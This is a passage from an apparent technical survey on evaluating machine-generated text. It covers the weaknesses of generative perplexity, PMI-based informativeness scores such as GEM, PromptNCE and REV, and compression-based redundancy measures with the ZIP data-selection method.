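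Ideally, one would subtract the true entropy instead, but it is too hard to estimate from samples. Among 1,024 long texts, nearly every text is unique, so the simplest estimate is close to $\ln 1{,}024$, or 6.9 nats per text, for almost any generator. By comparison, a real OpenWebText passage of 1,024 tokens has about 2,900 nats of surprisal under GPT-2 Large. Closing that gap requires strong assumptions about how the text is structured.

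### Earlier evidence that the likeliest text is bad

The derivation shows that generative perplexity favours the scorer's most likely text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that GPT-2 Large's most likely text is dull and repetitive. They had the model continue web pages using several methods of choosing tokens, then computed the perplexity of the continuations under the same model.

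| Method | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Always take the likeliest token | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (keep the 16 likeliest partial texts) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sample from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, here 95%. They found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next repetition more probable, for the vast majority of phrases they tried. They suggest that human writing keeps moving from predictable words to informative ones because people avoid stating the obvious. They argue that good generated text should match the perplexity of human text instead of minimising it.

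In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 sentences that covered a wide range of probabilities under a language model. Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell, a pattern the researchers named the *likelihood trap*. For one prompt about an American football team, a reasonable continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one that repeated the prompt had −14. Fewer than 0.5% of ordinary samples were likely enough to be in the range where ratings fell. This explains why generative perplexity can seem reliable on ordinary output but fail when someone searches for low values.

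*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) proposes that text seems human when its surprisal is close to the entropy of the model. Five people rated each story and news summary in the study. Texts whose surprisal was within one standard deviation of the entropy got higher ratings on average than the others, and the worst-rated stories tended to have surprisal far below the entropy.

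These studies suggest aiming for the perplexity of human text rather than the lowest perplexity. That would not be enough, because a great deal of nonsense also has the level of surprisal typical of human text. Periodic, for example, scores 19.6 on OpenWebText, which is closer to the 17.1 of real text than the scores of all but one of the twelve trained models that Franca and Tong tested.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, had already produced such nonsense on purpose. They damaged Wikipedia paragraphs in known ways and checked whether each measure got worse. In one test, they replaced the paragraphs with random strings of common four-word phrases such as "in the middle of". Under GPT-2 Large, the real paragraphs had a perplexity of 25.6, while strings built from the 100 most common phrases had 18.2 and strings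 built from the ten most common had 4.5. The first word of each phrase was hard to predict but the last ones were easy, so the average was low even though the phrases were unconnected. The effect was weaker with three-word phrases, where strings from the 100 most common scored 27.4, slightly worse than the real text.

In another test, adding ten copies of a paragraph's last four words to its end lowered the perplexity from 21.8 to 15.5, and adding thirty lowered it to 8.1. The same study also found that a scorer can reverse a ranking of generators by giving lower perplexity to text from related models. GPT-2 Small gave its lowest perplexity, 21.1, to text from a fine-tuned copy of itself, and about 24.4 to text from a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large. OPT, a larger model from another family, gave 24.2 to the text from GPT-2 Small and 17.2 to the text from GPT-2 Large.

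### Ranking the trained models again

Franca and Tong then scored twelve trained generators on OpenWebText in other ways. Six of their measures compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones. They also measured *Self-BLEU*, which is the overlap in short word sequences between texts from the same generator. Finally, they had language models and people choose one text from each pair, and converted the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a higher rating means more wins. The table shows a selection of the results. The mean rank is averaged over the six collection measures and runs from 1 to 16, because the four simple samplers are ranked alongside the twelve generators.

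| Source of text | Generative perplexity | Mean rank | Self-BLEU | Rating by Nemotron | Rating by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | – | 0.050 | 2553 | 1555 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 12.00 | 0.545 | 1691 | 1459 |
| Periodic | 19.6 | 15.08 | 1.000 | 679 | – |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 4.00 | 0.051 | 2026 | 1594 |
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 5.67 | 0.077 | 1817 | 1628 |
| Ordinary left-to-right model | 35.3 | 2.58 | 0.047 | 1681 | 1511 |
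| RePlaid | 70.6 | 2.83 | 0.048 | 1513 | 1495 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.08 | 0.044 | 1505 | 1406 |

CoBit-M had the best generative perplexity of the trained models but the worst mean rank. Its Self-BLEU is about eleven times that of real text, which means its texts share many phrases with one another. RePlaid's perplexity is more than three times CoBit-M's, yet its texts as a collection are much closer to real ones. No model came first on all six measures.

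More sampling steps can make the disagreement worse. As CoBit-M and another model, ELF-B, took more steps, their generative perplexity improved while their texts moved further from real text on one of the six measures. CoBit-M's texts became more like one another, and ELF-B's individual texts became more repetitive. *Promises, Outlooks and Challenges of Diffusion Language Modeling* (2024) found the same tendency in SEDD, whose repetition rate rose with the number of steps.

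Four language models judged 16,560 matches, with each pair shown in both orders. Three rated all four simple samplers below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, picked no winner in 93% of comparisons, mostly labeling both texts bad, and ranked Top-k IID third overall. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, left only 22% without a winner and produced the clearest separation.

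But Nemotron also ranked CoBit-M third among the trained models. A judge that compares two texts cannot detect that the generator has written nearly the same thing hundreds of times. Franca and Tong point out that any method that scores texts one at a time and averages the results has the same limitation. A generator always gets the highest average by repeating the single highest-scoring text, whether the scores come from a small frozen model, a large judge or a person.

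In the human study, nine people made 300 usable choices between 35-word openings, with 41 to 49 comparisons per source. They rated ELF-M and Plaid above real text, more likely because the excerpts were short and the sample small than because the models write better. Across the twelve trained models, the human and Nemotron ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67. The study left out the simple samplers because their texts are obvious nonsense, so its results apply only to differences between trained models.

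### The case for keeping generative perplexity

Franca and Tong's own data partly support generative perplexity. Among the twelve trained models, its rank correlation with Nemotron's ratings was 0.90, but it fell to 0.46 when they added the four samplers. Low perplexity seems to be a fairly good sign of fluent text when nobody is trying to exploit the score.

Pynadath and colleagues accept that a single perplexity figure is uninformative and propose comparing models at equal diversity. They run each model at a range of temperatures, plot generative perplexity against unigram entropy, and call the resulting curve a *generative frontier*. By the decomposition, if two generators have the same entropy $H(G)$, the one with the lower generative perplexity must have the smaller divergence from the scorer, because low variety in broken text can no longer offset a large divergence.

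To decide which part of the curve matters, they measured the entropy of real OpenWebText passages. It averaged 5.43 nats, with the middle half between 5.37 and 5.55. Of the three models they compared, Duo had the best perplexity at the entropy of real text, and CANDI had the highest entropy at the perplexity of real text. The rankings at different temperatures contradicted each other because they compared different points on the same curves.

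The method assumes that the scorer is a good proxy for real text, that generative perplexity ranks generators by their cross-entropy, and that unigram entropy ranks them by their true entropy. Pynadath and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that unigram entropy approximates an upper limit on true entropy per token. But a generator's true entropy can be far below that limit. Periodic's is zero, even though its unigram entropy is higher than that of real text. The 400-token version would look suspicious because its entropy is outside the normal range, but the versions that score between 4.73 and 7.14 are inside it and would beat every genuine model on the plot.

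The assumption is more plausible for models trained in similar ways and varied only in temperature, the case Pynadath and colleagues had in mind. For such models, a frontier is clearly better than a single number. But it is not a reliable test of a system that has been optimized for the score, whether by its developers or through training.

Even with true entropy matched perfectly, generative perplexity would barely reflect what a generator leaves out, because $D(G \,\|\, R)$ barely penalises omissions. Suppose a tenth of real texts are sports reports, the scorer matches real text perfectly, and a generator writes only flawless sports reports. Its divergence is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats per text. Over 1,024 tokens, that raises generative perplexity by about 0.2% at a given entropy.

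### What to report instead

Franca and Tong recommend a set of measures with different weaknesses. To judge the quality of individual texts, they prefer pairwise ratings from a language model that agrees reasonably well with people, although LLM judges can be manipulated too. They would report two checks on variety alongside the ratings:

- unigram entropy, which reveals repetition within a text
- position-wise entropy, which reveals the same text recurring across samples.

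To test whether the texts as a collection resemble real ones, they recommend four comparisons that rely on different features:

- *MAUVE*, which sorts real and generated texts into clusters using GPT-2's internal representations and compares how many of each fall into every cluster
- *Gradient Moment*, which compares the average changes that real and generated texts would make to GPT-2's weights in training
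- *Energy Distance*, computed on hand-designed features such as the use of names and the structure of the discourse
- *Jeffreys coding divergence*, which uses compression and needs no neural network.

The variety of features matters more than the choice of formula. Franca and Tong got nearly identical rankings when they applied four distance formulas to the same model's representations. Changing the model that supplied the representations moved some generators a long way, with ELF-M dropping from second to ninth.

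MAUVE on its own can largely miss errors at the start of a text. He et al. replaced ten tokens in each text with random ones, and the GPT-2 version's score fell by only 1.3% when those tokens were at the start but by 99.4% when they were at the end. MAUVE scores also rise as the number of texts falls, so scores from studies with different sample sizes are not comparable.

Franca and Tong also advise reporting results for several numbers of sampling steps and stating the numerical precision used in sampling. Anyone who needs generative perplexity for comparison with older work can divide it by $\exp(H_{\text{pos}})$, which corrects for Periodic but not for Mirror. Franca and Tong would also require any new measure to rank simple samplers such as Periodic and Mirror last.

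## Scoring informativeness by how much one text helps predict another

Generative perplexity depends only on the scorer and the text itself, so a loop of common tokens can get a good score without being informative. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the *candidate*, the text being judged, lowers the scorer's surprisal on a second text. A loop of common tokens should get a low PMI score because it does not make another text, such as an article or review, easier to predict.

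### A summary and its source

In 1998 Eduard Hovy and Chin-Yew Lin proposed judging a summary by having three people guess the source document letter by letter, one while looking at the document, one with only the summary, and one with no help. The fewer guesses the person with the summary needs, the better the summary. In a small trial, the three players' totals differed by about a factor of ten, but guessing without help sometimes took more than three hours.

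Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2022), in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*, replaced the players with GPT-2. If $s(D)$ is the surprisal of the document and $s(D \mid S)$ its surprisal after the summary, their two scores are

$$\text{Information Difference} = s(D) - s(D \mid S), \qquad \text{Shannon Score} = \frac{s(D) - s(D \mid S)}{s(D) - s(D \mid D)}.$$

The Information Difference is the PMI of the summary and the document. The Shannon Score is the Information Difference divided by the gain from putting the document itself in the prompt, which is roughly the largest gain any summary could produce.

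In one example, a news report about a whale's record migration had a surprisal of 580 on its own and 52 when it followed a copy of itself. A good one-sentence summary lowered the surprisal to 482, for a Shannon Score of (580 − 482)/(580 − 52), or about 0.19. A nonsensical sentence made mostly of words from the report lowered it to 540, for a score of 0.08. The nonsensical sentence scored about 40% as high as the good summary just because it shared some of the report's vocabulary.

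For each of 100 news articles, Egan and colleagues scored the original human-written summary, a shuffled version of it, and a summary of a different article. The original scored highest every time, but never above 0.4.

They also ranked 17 summarisation systems and compared the order with experts' ratings, using Kendall's correlation. The Information Difference correlated at 0.66 with relevance and 0.47 with coherence. ROUGE-1, a standard measure of word overlap that needs a human-written summary for comparison, reached 0.41 and 0.25. On an older collection from 2001, the Information Difference correlated at 0.30 with human judgements of coverage, which was not statistically significant.

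More context and larger scorers did not help. Many of the articles were too long for GPT-2's context window, so Egan and colleagues scored each sentence separately, with the summary in front. Adding the preceding sentence lowered the correlation with relevance from 0.66 to 0.54, probably because that sentence already supplied some of the information the summary would have. Larger versions of GPT-2 predicted the articles better, but the improvement was about the same with and without the summary.

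Both scores favour long summaries. The Information Difference correlated with length at 0.54, compared with 0.21 for the experts' relevance ratings, so it is best to compare summaries of similar length.

### Comparing a review with another review

A peer review can be scored by how well it helps predict another review of the same paper, which serves as the *reference*. The paper itself is a poor reference because a good review makes points that the paper does not. The idea comes from economics, where Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction* in 2005. They suggested paying each person according to how well that person's report predicts someone else's report on the same thing. If the other person is honest, honesty earns the highest expected payment.

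The payment rule requires knowing how probable each report is given another. Working this out is feasible when reports are "good" or "bad", but not when they are paragraphs of prose. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to supply the probabilities. They tested the method on reviews of 300 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020, before AI-written reviews were common. Human reviews scored highest on average, followed by reviews from GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5.

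Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues turned this payment rule into an evaluation score called GEM, the *Generative Estimator for Mutual Information*. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o rewrites the candidate and the reference as lists of short lines, each beginning with "The reviewer appreciates", "criticizes", "questions" or "suggests".
2. The rewritten candidate goes into a prompt that asks the scorer to act as the paper's second reviewer. The scorer computes the log-probability of the rewritten reference as the reply.
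3. The scorer repeats the calculation with "Not Available" in place of the candidate.
4. The score is the first log-probability minus the second.
5. Averaging the scores over many papers gives an estimate of mutual information.

If $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{y}$ are the rewritten candidate and reference, then

$$\mathrm{GEM}(x, y) = \log q(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}) - \log q(\hat{y}).$$

Without the rewriting, two reviews could help predict each other merely because their authors write in a similar style. But the instructions also tell GPT-4o to leave out the paper's topics, methods and findings. The scorer therefore compares general verdicts, such as a complaint about limited experiments, without much of the detail that makes a criticism useful.

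A variant called GEM-S also puts a synopsis $\theta$ of the paper, usually its abstract, in both prompts:

$$\text{GEM-S}(\theta, x, y) = \log q(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}, \theta) - \log q(\hat{y} \mid \theta).$$

A review that only repeats the abstract can get a positive GEM score, because the reference probably mentions the same points. It gets little credit under GEM-S, because the scorer is already given the abstract.

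### A worked example

Suppose the rewritten reference has a log-probability of −120 nats when the prompt contains neither the abstract nor a candidate. The table gives invented values for two candidates, one with specific criticisms and one that is generic.

| Candidate in the prompt | Log-probability, no abstract | Gain (GEM) | Log-probability, with abstract | Gain (GEM-S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
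| None | −120 | – | −110 | – |
| Specific review | −95 | 25 | −94 | 16 |
| Generic review | −112 | 8 | −109 | 1 |

The abstract alone raises the reference's log-probability by 10 nats. Seven of the generic review's 8 nats come from information that is also in the abstract, so its GEM-S score is 1. Overlap with the abstract accounts for 9 of the specific review's 25 nats, so its GEM-S score is 16. The specific review scores about three times as high as the generic one under GEM and 16 times as high under GEM-S. A review of the wrong paper could lower the reference's log-probability and get a negative score.

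Real scores shrink in the same way. Xu and colleagues had 20 language models review papers submitted to ICLR in 2023. Claude 3 Opus had the highest average GEM score, 25.8. Its score dropped to 11.5 when the prompt included the abstract, and to 5.9 when the prompt also listed the strengths and weaknesses that each paper's authors had stated.

The choice of synopsis also changed how the models compared with human reviewers. Several models beat the reviewers on GEM and on GEM-S with the abstract, but the reviewers scored highest when the prompt included the authors' own claims. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong models repeat what authors say about their work, while human reviewers don't. Because the synopsis determines what counts as informative, anyone using GEM-S should choose it before seeing the results.

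### Agreement with human judgement

Xu and colleagues tested GEM against human judgement on about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals from a graduate course. The instructor had graded each review A, B or C. The researchers scored each review against the other reviews of the same proposal, then computed the rank correlation between the scores and the grades. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to grade the reviews directly and computed BARTScore, which uses the probability of one text given another without subtracting a baseline.

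| Score | Correlation with grades |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.54 |
| GEM-S | 0.48 |
| GEM | 0.43 |
| GEM without rewriting | 0.30 |
| BARTScore recall (reference given candidate) | 0.16 |
| BARTScore precision (candidate given reference) | −0.51 |

With so few reviews, the gap between GEM-S and the GPT-4o judge could easily be due to chance. The differences lower in the table suggest why GEM works. BARTScore recall is similar to a version of GEM without the rewriting or the subtraction. Some references are harder to predict than others regardless of the candidate, and subtracting the baseline removes that difference.

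BARTScore precision has a strongly negative correlation because it is higher for more probable reviews, and longer, more detailed reviews are less probable. In another experiment, deleting half of a review's sentences raised this score by 0.63 standard deviations.

GEM still depends on a large model for the rewriting. Its correlation with the grades fell to 0.27 when Llama 3.2, with 90 billion parameters, replaced GPT-4o for this step. The scorer's size seems to matter less, at least for ranking whole systems, since the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 produced mostly the same rankings.

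Xu and colleagues also tested whether the scores fall after a *degradation*, an edit that removes relevant content. They took 300 of the ICLR papers, with one human review of each as the candidate and two others as references. The table shows the average change in each score, in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
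| Delete every other sentence and let GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replace it with a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |

The GPT-4o judge was the most sensitive to missing sentences, but it preferred reviews by Claude 3 Sonnet, which had seen only the abstract, to reviews by people who had access to the whole paper. GEM-S penalised Claude's reviews more than any other change, as it should, because its prompt already contained the abstract. In a similar test, replacing each restaurant review with one of a different restaurant lowered GEM by 0.52 standard deviations but the judge's score by only 0.20.

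These are averages, and GEM is much less reliable for single reviews. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a drop of 0.41 standard deviations means an intact review would score higher than a randomly chosen shortened one only about 61% of the time. For the judge's drop of 1.29, the figure is about 82%.

### What the theory guarantees

Suppose reviewer L's reviews carry no information beyond what is in reviewer H's, so that one could produce reviews like L's by deleting or randomly altering parts of H's. H is then *more informative* in a sense defined by the statistician David Blackwell. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough papers, H's average GEM score is at least L's minus a small error $\epsilon$. The reference does not need to be a perfect review. The proof has four steps:

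1. The baseline $\log q(y)$ is the same for both reviewers, so only the average of $\log q(y \mid x)$ matters.
2. Assume that the scorer's distribution for the reference, given any review by H, is within $\epsilon$ nats of the true one. H's average is then at least $-H(Y \mid X_H) - \epsilon$.
3. Cross-entropy is never below entropy, so L's average is at most $-H(Y \mid X_L)$, however good or bad the scorer is.
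4. By the data-processing inequality, $I(X_H; Y) \ge I(X_L; Y)$, which means that $H(Y \mid X_H) \le H(Y \mid X_L)$. Combining this with steps 2 and 3 gives the result.

In step 2, "within $\epsilon$" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the scorer's distribution from the true one, $D(p \,\|\, q)$. Lu and colleagues state the assumption in this order, but Xu and colleagues reverse the two distributions, and the reversed assumption does not support this step.

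Xu and colleagues call the assumption strong, and nobody can check it directly because the true distribution is unknown. The error also adds up over the reference, so a scorer that is off by 0.1 nats per token has an $\epsilon$ of 10 nats on a 100-token reference. Claude 3 Opus led GPT-4o by only 5.7 nats on GEM, so an error that large would make the guarantee useless for comparing them.

Xu and colleagues tested one consequence of accurate probabilities, which is that the joint probability of two reviews should be the same whichever one the scorer reads first. Over 5,328 pairs, the joint probabilities computed in the two orders had a rank correlation of 0.94. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both include the surprisal of both reviews, which depends heavily on their length.

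The guarantee also covers only pairs in which one reviewer's information is a degraded version of the other's, so it does not rank two reviewers who notice different flaws. Even true mutual information differs from quality. By the data-processing inequality, rewriting cannot increase the true mutual information between two reviews, yet it raised GEM's correlation with the grades from 0.30 to 0.43. Rewriting removed information that the reviews shared but that had little to do with their quality.

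### When there is no independent reference

GEM can use an imperfect reference, but the reference has to be independent of the candidate, because a model's reviews may get an unfair advantage when the same model wrote the references. A review can also be at an unfair disadvantage when it points out something every other reviewer missed. Suppose one reviewer in three notices that a central proof is wrong. The other two reviews do not mention the error, so pointing it out does not make those reviews more likely, and may make them less likely if they praise the proof.

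Some tasks have no second response. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) replaces the second person with repeated runs of the same system. The method also needs a *critic*, a rule that sorts answers into types and treats answers of the same type as equivalent.

Take a random question and have the system answer it. Then run the system on the same question until it gives another answer of the same type, and let $\tau_{\text{same}}$ be the number of runs this takes. Next, run it on randomly chosen questions until an answer of that type turns up, and let $\tau_{\text{new}}$ be the number of runs. The score is

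$$W = h_{\tau_{\text{new}} - 1} - h_{\tau_{\text{same}} - 1}, \qquad h_m = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{m}, \quad h_0 = 0.$$

This works because if an event has probability $p$ on each try and first happens on try $\tau$, the average of $h_{\tau - 1}$ is exactly $-\ln p$. Suppose a type of answer appears in half of all runs on this question but in only an eighth of runs on random questions. The average score for that answer is then $\ln(0.5/0.125)$, or about 1.39 nats. Averaged over questions and answers, the score equals the mutual information between the question and the type of answer, and computing it doesn't require token probabilities.

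Measuring how much two runs on the same question have in common underestimates how much the answers reveal about the question. If the question is the outcome of a fair coin flip and each answer reports it wrongly 10% of the time, an answer contains 0.37 nats of information about the flip, but two answers share only 0.22 nats.

With $m$ answer types, the method needs up to $1 + 2m$ runs on average. Long answers are almost never identical, so the critic has to sort them into fairly few types, which loses any differences between answers of the same type. A single score is also noisy, so a useful estimate requires many questions.

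Robertson proves that a system cannot raise its expected score by scrambling its honest answers. But the score measures how well the answers identify the question, not whether they are correct. A system that gave each question its own wrong answer, and gave that same answer every time, would get the highest possible score. So would a system that just repeated the question. Most of the proofs have been checked by computer, but the method has not yet been tried on real text.

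### When the provider hides the probabilities

GEM needs a scorer whose token probabilities are available, which rules out many commercial models. An alternative is to ask a model to state its estimates in words. Lu and colleagues tried a simple version, in which GPT-4 rates from −3 to 3 how strongly one review supports or contradicts each judgement in another. The sum of these ratings replaces PMI.

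Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, ask for actual probabilities. Their test data include a word-association experiment in which people see a word and say the first word that comes to mind. After "shove", 94% of people said "push", but "push" makes up 0.05% of responses to all words. The PMI is therefore $\ln(0.94/0.0005)$, or about 7.54 nats.

To estimate the first number, PromptNCE gives the model the word "shove" and a short list of possible responses, including "push", and asks for the probability of each. The list also includes OTHER, which covers every unlisted response. Suppose the model would give "push" a probability of 0.3, the other listed words 0.1 in total, and unlisted words 0.6. Without OTHER, the listed probabilities would have to add up to 1, so "push" would get 0.75. PromptNCE uses a separate prompt, with a few examples from the dataset, to estimate how common "push"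 is as a response to any word. The estimated PMI is the logarithm of the first estimate minus the logarithm of the second.

With Claude Sonnet 4, adding OTHER raised the rank correlation between estimated and true conditional probabilities from 0.21 to 0.45 on the word associations. The improvement was small on a dataset with 28 emotion labels, and there was none on a dataset with three labels, where the list was already complete. For PMI, the best correlations on the three datasets were between 0.58 and 0.78, and OTHER made little difference.

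The main difficulty was estimating how common each response is overall. Using the true frequencies raised PromptNCE's correlation on the word associations from 0.70 to 0.88. But ranking pairs by those frequencies alone gave 0.86, so the model's estimate of how the two words are related added little. On the emotion labels, the true frequencies alone did better (0.77) than PromptNCE combined with them (0.65).

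Woodrow and Piech also tested a case that is harder for GEM. A teacher read code by 100 programming students and wrote a short summary of what each one understood. A useful summary should make a student's programs easier to predict than a generic summary does. PromptNCE scored the teacher's summary above the generic one in 88% of comparisons using the code the teacher had read, and in 73.5% using later code. GEM with an 8-billion-parameter scorer did so in 27% and 18%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

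This comparison changes both the method and the model, since Claude Sonnet 4 is much stronger than an 8-billion-parameter Llama. In the tests of conditional probabilities, GEM with a 70-billion-parameter scorer came close to PromptNCE on two of the three datasets, while the 8-billion-parameter version was far behind. A small scorer that works for matching one review to another may therefore fail to connect an English description to a computer program. Before using PMI on a new kind of text, it is worth checking that the scorer gives higher scores to a few expert-written texts than to generic ones.

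### Whether an explanation adds anything

PMI can also be used to score a *rationale*, a written explanation of why an answer is correct, by how much the rationale raises the answer's probability. But a rationale that merely states the answer would score very well.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, deal with this by comparing the rationale with an empty one. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", the empty rationale $b$ says that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. The score for a rationale $r$ and an answer $y$ is

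$$\mathrm{REV} = \log g[r, b](y) - \log g'[b](y),$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are two copies of T5, a language model from Google, fine-tuned to predict the answer with and without the real rationale. The empty rationale plays the same role as the abstract in GEM-S. A positive score means that the rationale adds information in support of the answer, zero means that it adds nothing, and a negative score means that it points to a different answer. Chen and colleagues stress that a rationale for a wrong answer can also get a positive score, so REV does not replace checking the answer.

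Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *RORA* that a good explanation can often add very little under this method, because the empty rationale contains the answer and $g'$ can already predict it almost perfectly. They tested REV on true-or-false questions, using relevant facts written by people as the explanations. The "simple gain" in the table is how much adding the explanation to the question raises the answer's log-probability.

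| Rationale | Simple gain | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |
| The question and answer as one statement | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |

Stating the answer gave a simple gain of 0.673 nats, close to the $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats needed to settle an even choice between true and false. REV also ranked the bare answer above the real explanation. Jiang and colleagues propose RORA to correct this. A very simple model first finds the words that give the answer away. A second model then writes versions of the rationale in which those words point to each possible answer. Training on all the versions teaches the evaluator to ignore such words, so stating the answer no longer helps much.

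RORA also ranked rationales from four language models in the same order as human raters did, with GPT-4 first and Flan-T5 last, whereas REV ranked Flan-T5 first.

REV and RORA both require training, but a frozen scorer can compute the simple gain without any. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses PMI in a similar way to measure how informative a model's written reasoning is. However, a high gain does not show that the reasoning is sound. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) scrambled the words of models' written reasoning and found that they still helped a model predict the answer. Keeping the original order only within runs of three words recovered much of the benefit lost to scrambling, even though the argument as a whole no longer made sense.

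## Measuring redundancy by compression and cutting predictable text

When applied within a single text, PMI measures redundancy, because a passage that is easy to predict from earlier ones adds little to them. File-compression programs measure redundancy more crudely, without a language model. Developers use compression to choose training data and a small model's surprisal to shorten prompts before passing them to a larger model.

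### Compression rate and compression distance

If a text $x$ takes up $|x|$ bytes, and $C(x)$ bytes after compression, its *compression rate* is

$$r(x) = \frac{C(x)}{|x|}.$$

A low rate means the text is redundant. Some researchers report the inverse, usually called the *compression ratio*, for which a high number means redundancy. For example, gzip's rate of 32.3% on Wikipedia is a ratio of about 3.1.

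The *normalised compression distance*, which Rudi Cilibrasi and Paul Vitányi popularised, compares two texts by compressing them separately and then joined together as $xy$:

$$\mathrm{NCD}(x, y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}.$$

If $y$ is a copy of $x$, the joined text compresses to little more than $x$ alone, and the distance is close to 0. If the texts have nothing in common, $C(xy)$ is about $C(x) + C(y)$, and the distance is close to 1.

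When the compressor is a language model, code length equals surprisal, so $C(xy) = s(x) + s(y \mid x)$. If $y$ is the more surprising of the two texts, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{NCD}(x, y) = \frac{s(y \mid x)}{s(y)} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{pmi}(x; y)}{s(y)}.$$

The distance is then the share of $y$'s surprisal that remains after reading $x$.

### A paraphrase that gzip misses

Gzip searches the previous 32 kilobytes for a string of at least three characters that matches the text it is about to encode. If it finds one, it writes a short pointer to the earlier string. Otherwise it writes the characters out, which takes 8 bits per ordinary character in a very short file.

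Suppose a text begins "The ferry is late." and continues with one of the three sentences in the table. The gzip figures follow from gzip's coding rules and exclude the fixed overhead of a file. The language model's figures are invented.

| Second sentence | Gzip: bits alone | Gzip: bits after the first sentence | Gzip: distance | Model: bits alone | Model: bits after the first sentence | Model: distance |
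|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry is late. | 144 | 16 | 0.11 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Our boat won't be on time. | 208 | 208 | 1.00 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Cows eat grass. | 120 | 120 | 1.00 | 22 | 22 | 1.00 |

Both compressors detect the exact copy. The paraphrase shares no string of three characters with the first sentence, so gzip finds no more redundancy in it than in the sentence about cows. The language model has learned that ferries are boats and that "late" and "on time" belong to the same subject, so it needs 18 fewer bits to encode the paraphrase when given the first sentence.

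Gzip can look further back than some small scorers. For example, it can detect that a paragraph was copied from 10 kilobytes earlier, but GPT-2 can't, because its window of 1,024 tokens holds only about 5 kilobytes of English. LZMA2, the compressor in 7-Zip, can look back almost without limit. Delétang and colleagues found that it reduced Wikipedia to 50.0% of its size when compressing it in 2,048-byte pieces, but to 23.0% as a single file. Short texts generally compress less well than long ones, so compression rates are only comparable between texts of similar length.

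Neither kind of compressor solves the noise problem, because random bytes don't compress and so score as the least redundant data. In the same experiments, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, compressed Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size. Random data came out at 100.8% of its original size with Chinchilla and 100% with gzip.

### Choosing training data by compression

Perplexity filters score each document separately, so they can keep a thousand good documents with the same content. A compressor can score a whole collection. *Entropy Law* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that if average quality stays the same, a model learns more from data that compresses less. The paper defines the compression ratio as original size divided by compressed size, so a lower ratio is better.

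Finding the least compressible subset of a large pool would mean trying too many combinations. Their method, ZIP, builds one up step by step:

1. Compress every example on its own and shortlist those with the lowest ratios.
2. Add each shortlisted example to the data already selected, compress the result, and keep the examples that give the lowest ratios.
3. From these, build a small batch one example at a time, always adding the one that keeps the batch's ratio lowest.
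4. Add the batch to the selected data and repeat until there is enough.

Yin and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000 conversations and instructions. They had every other method select the same number of tokens, fine-tuned two models on each selection, and tested them on MT-bench, where a language model grades answers out of 10.

| Selection method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Tokens per example (Mistral) | Selection time (Mistral) |
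|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.85 | 7.16 | 976 | 10 seconds |
| Highest perplexity | 6.89 | 7.09 | 981 | 8 hours |
| Superfiltering | 6.12 | 6.59 | 1,579 | 14 hours |
| ZIP | 7.08 | 7.28 | 543 | 4.5 hours, without a GPU |

Superfiltering, which selects pairs by GPT-2's IFD scores, did much worse than random selection here, although it did well in its original tests. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the budget, because earlier studies compared equal numbers of examples, which favours methods that pick long ones.

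The same argument weakens the case for ZIP. The examples it selected were so short that the budget covered 10,000 of them, compared with about 5,600 random ones. ZIP's advantage may come from having more examples, and the experiment did not compare them with randomly chosen short examples. ZIP also improved on random selection by only 0.23 and 0.12 points.

ZIP depends on the assumption of constant quality because gibberish compresses worst of all. The assumption was reasonable for this pool, which contained only fairly good examples. ChatGPT's average quality ratings for the selections were all between 3.95 and 4.10 out of 5. On a raw web crawl, ZIP's first step would shortlist garbled pages. The choice of compressor also matters. Yin and colleagues mention DEFLATE, the algorithm inside gzip, as an example. Its memory holds only 32 kilobytes, so ZIP's second step would compare a new example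 with only the last dozen or so selected ones.

### Coding real and generated text with each other's coder

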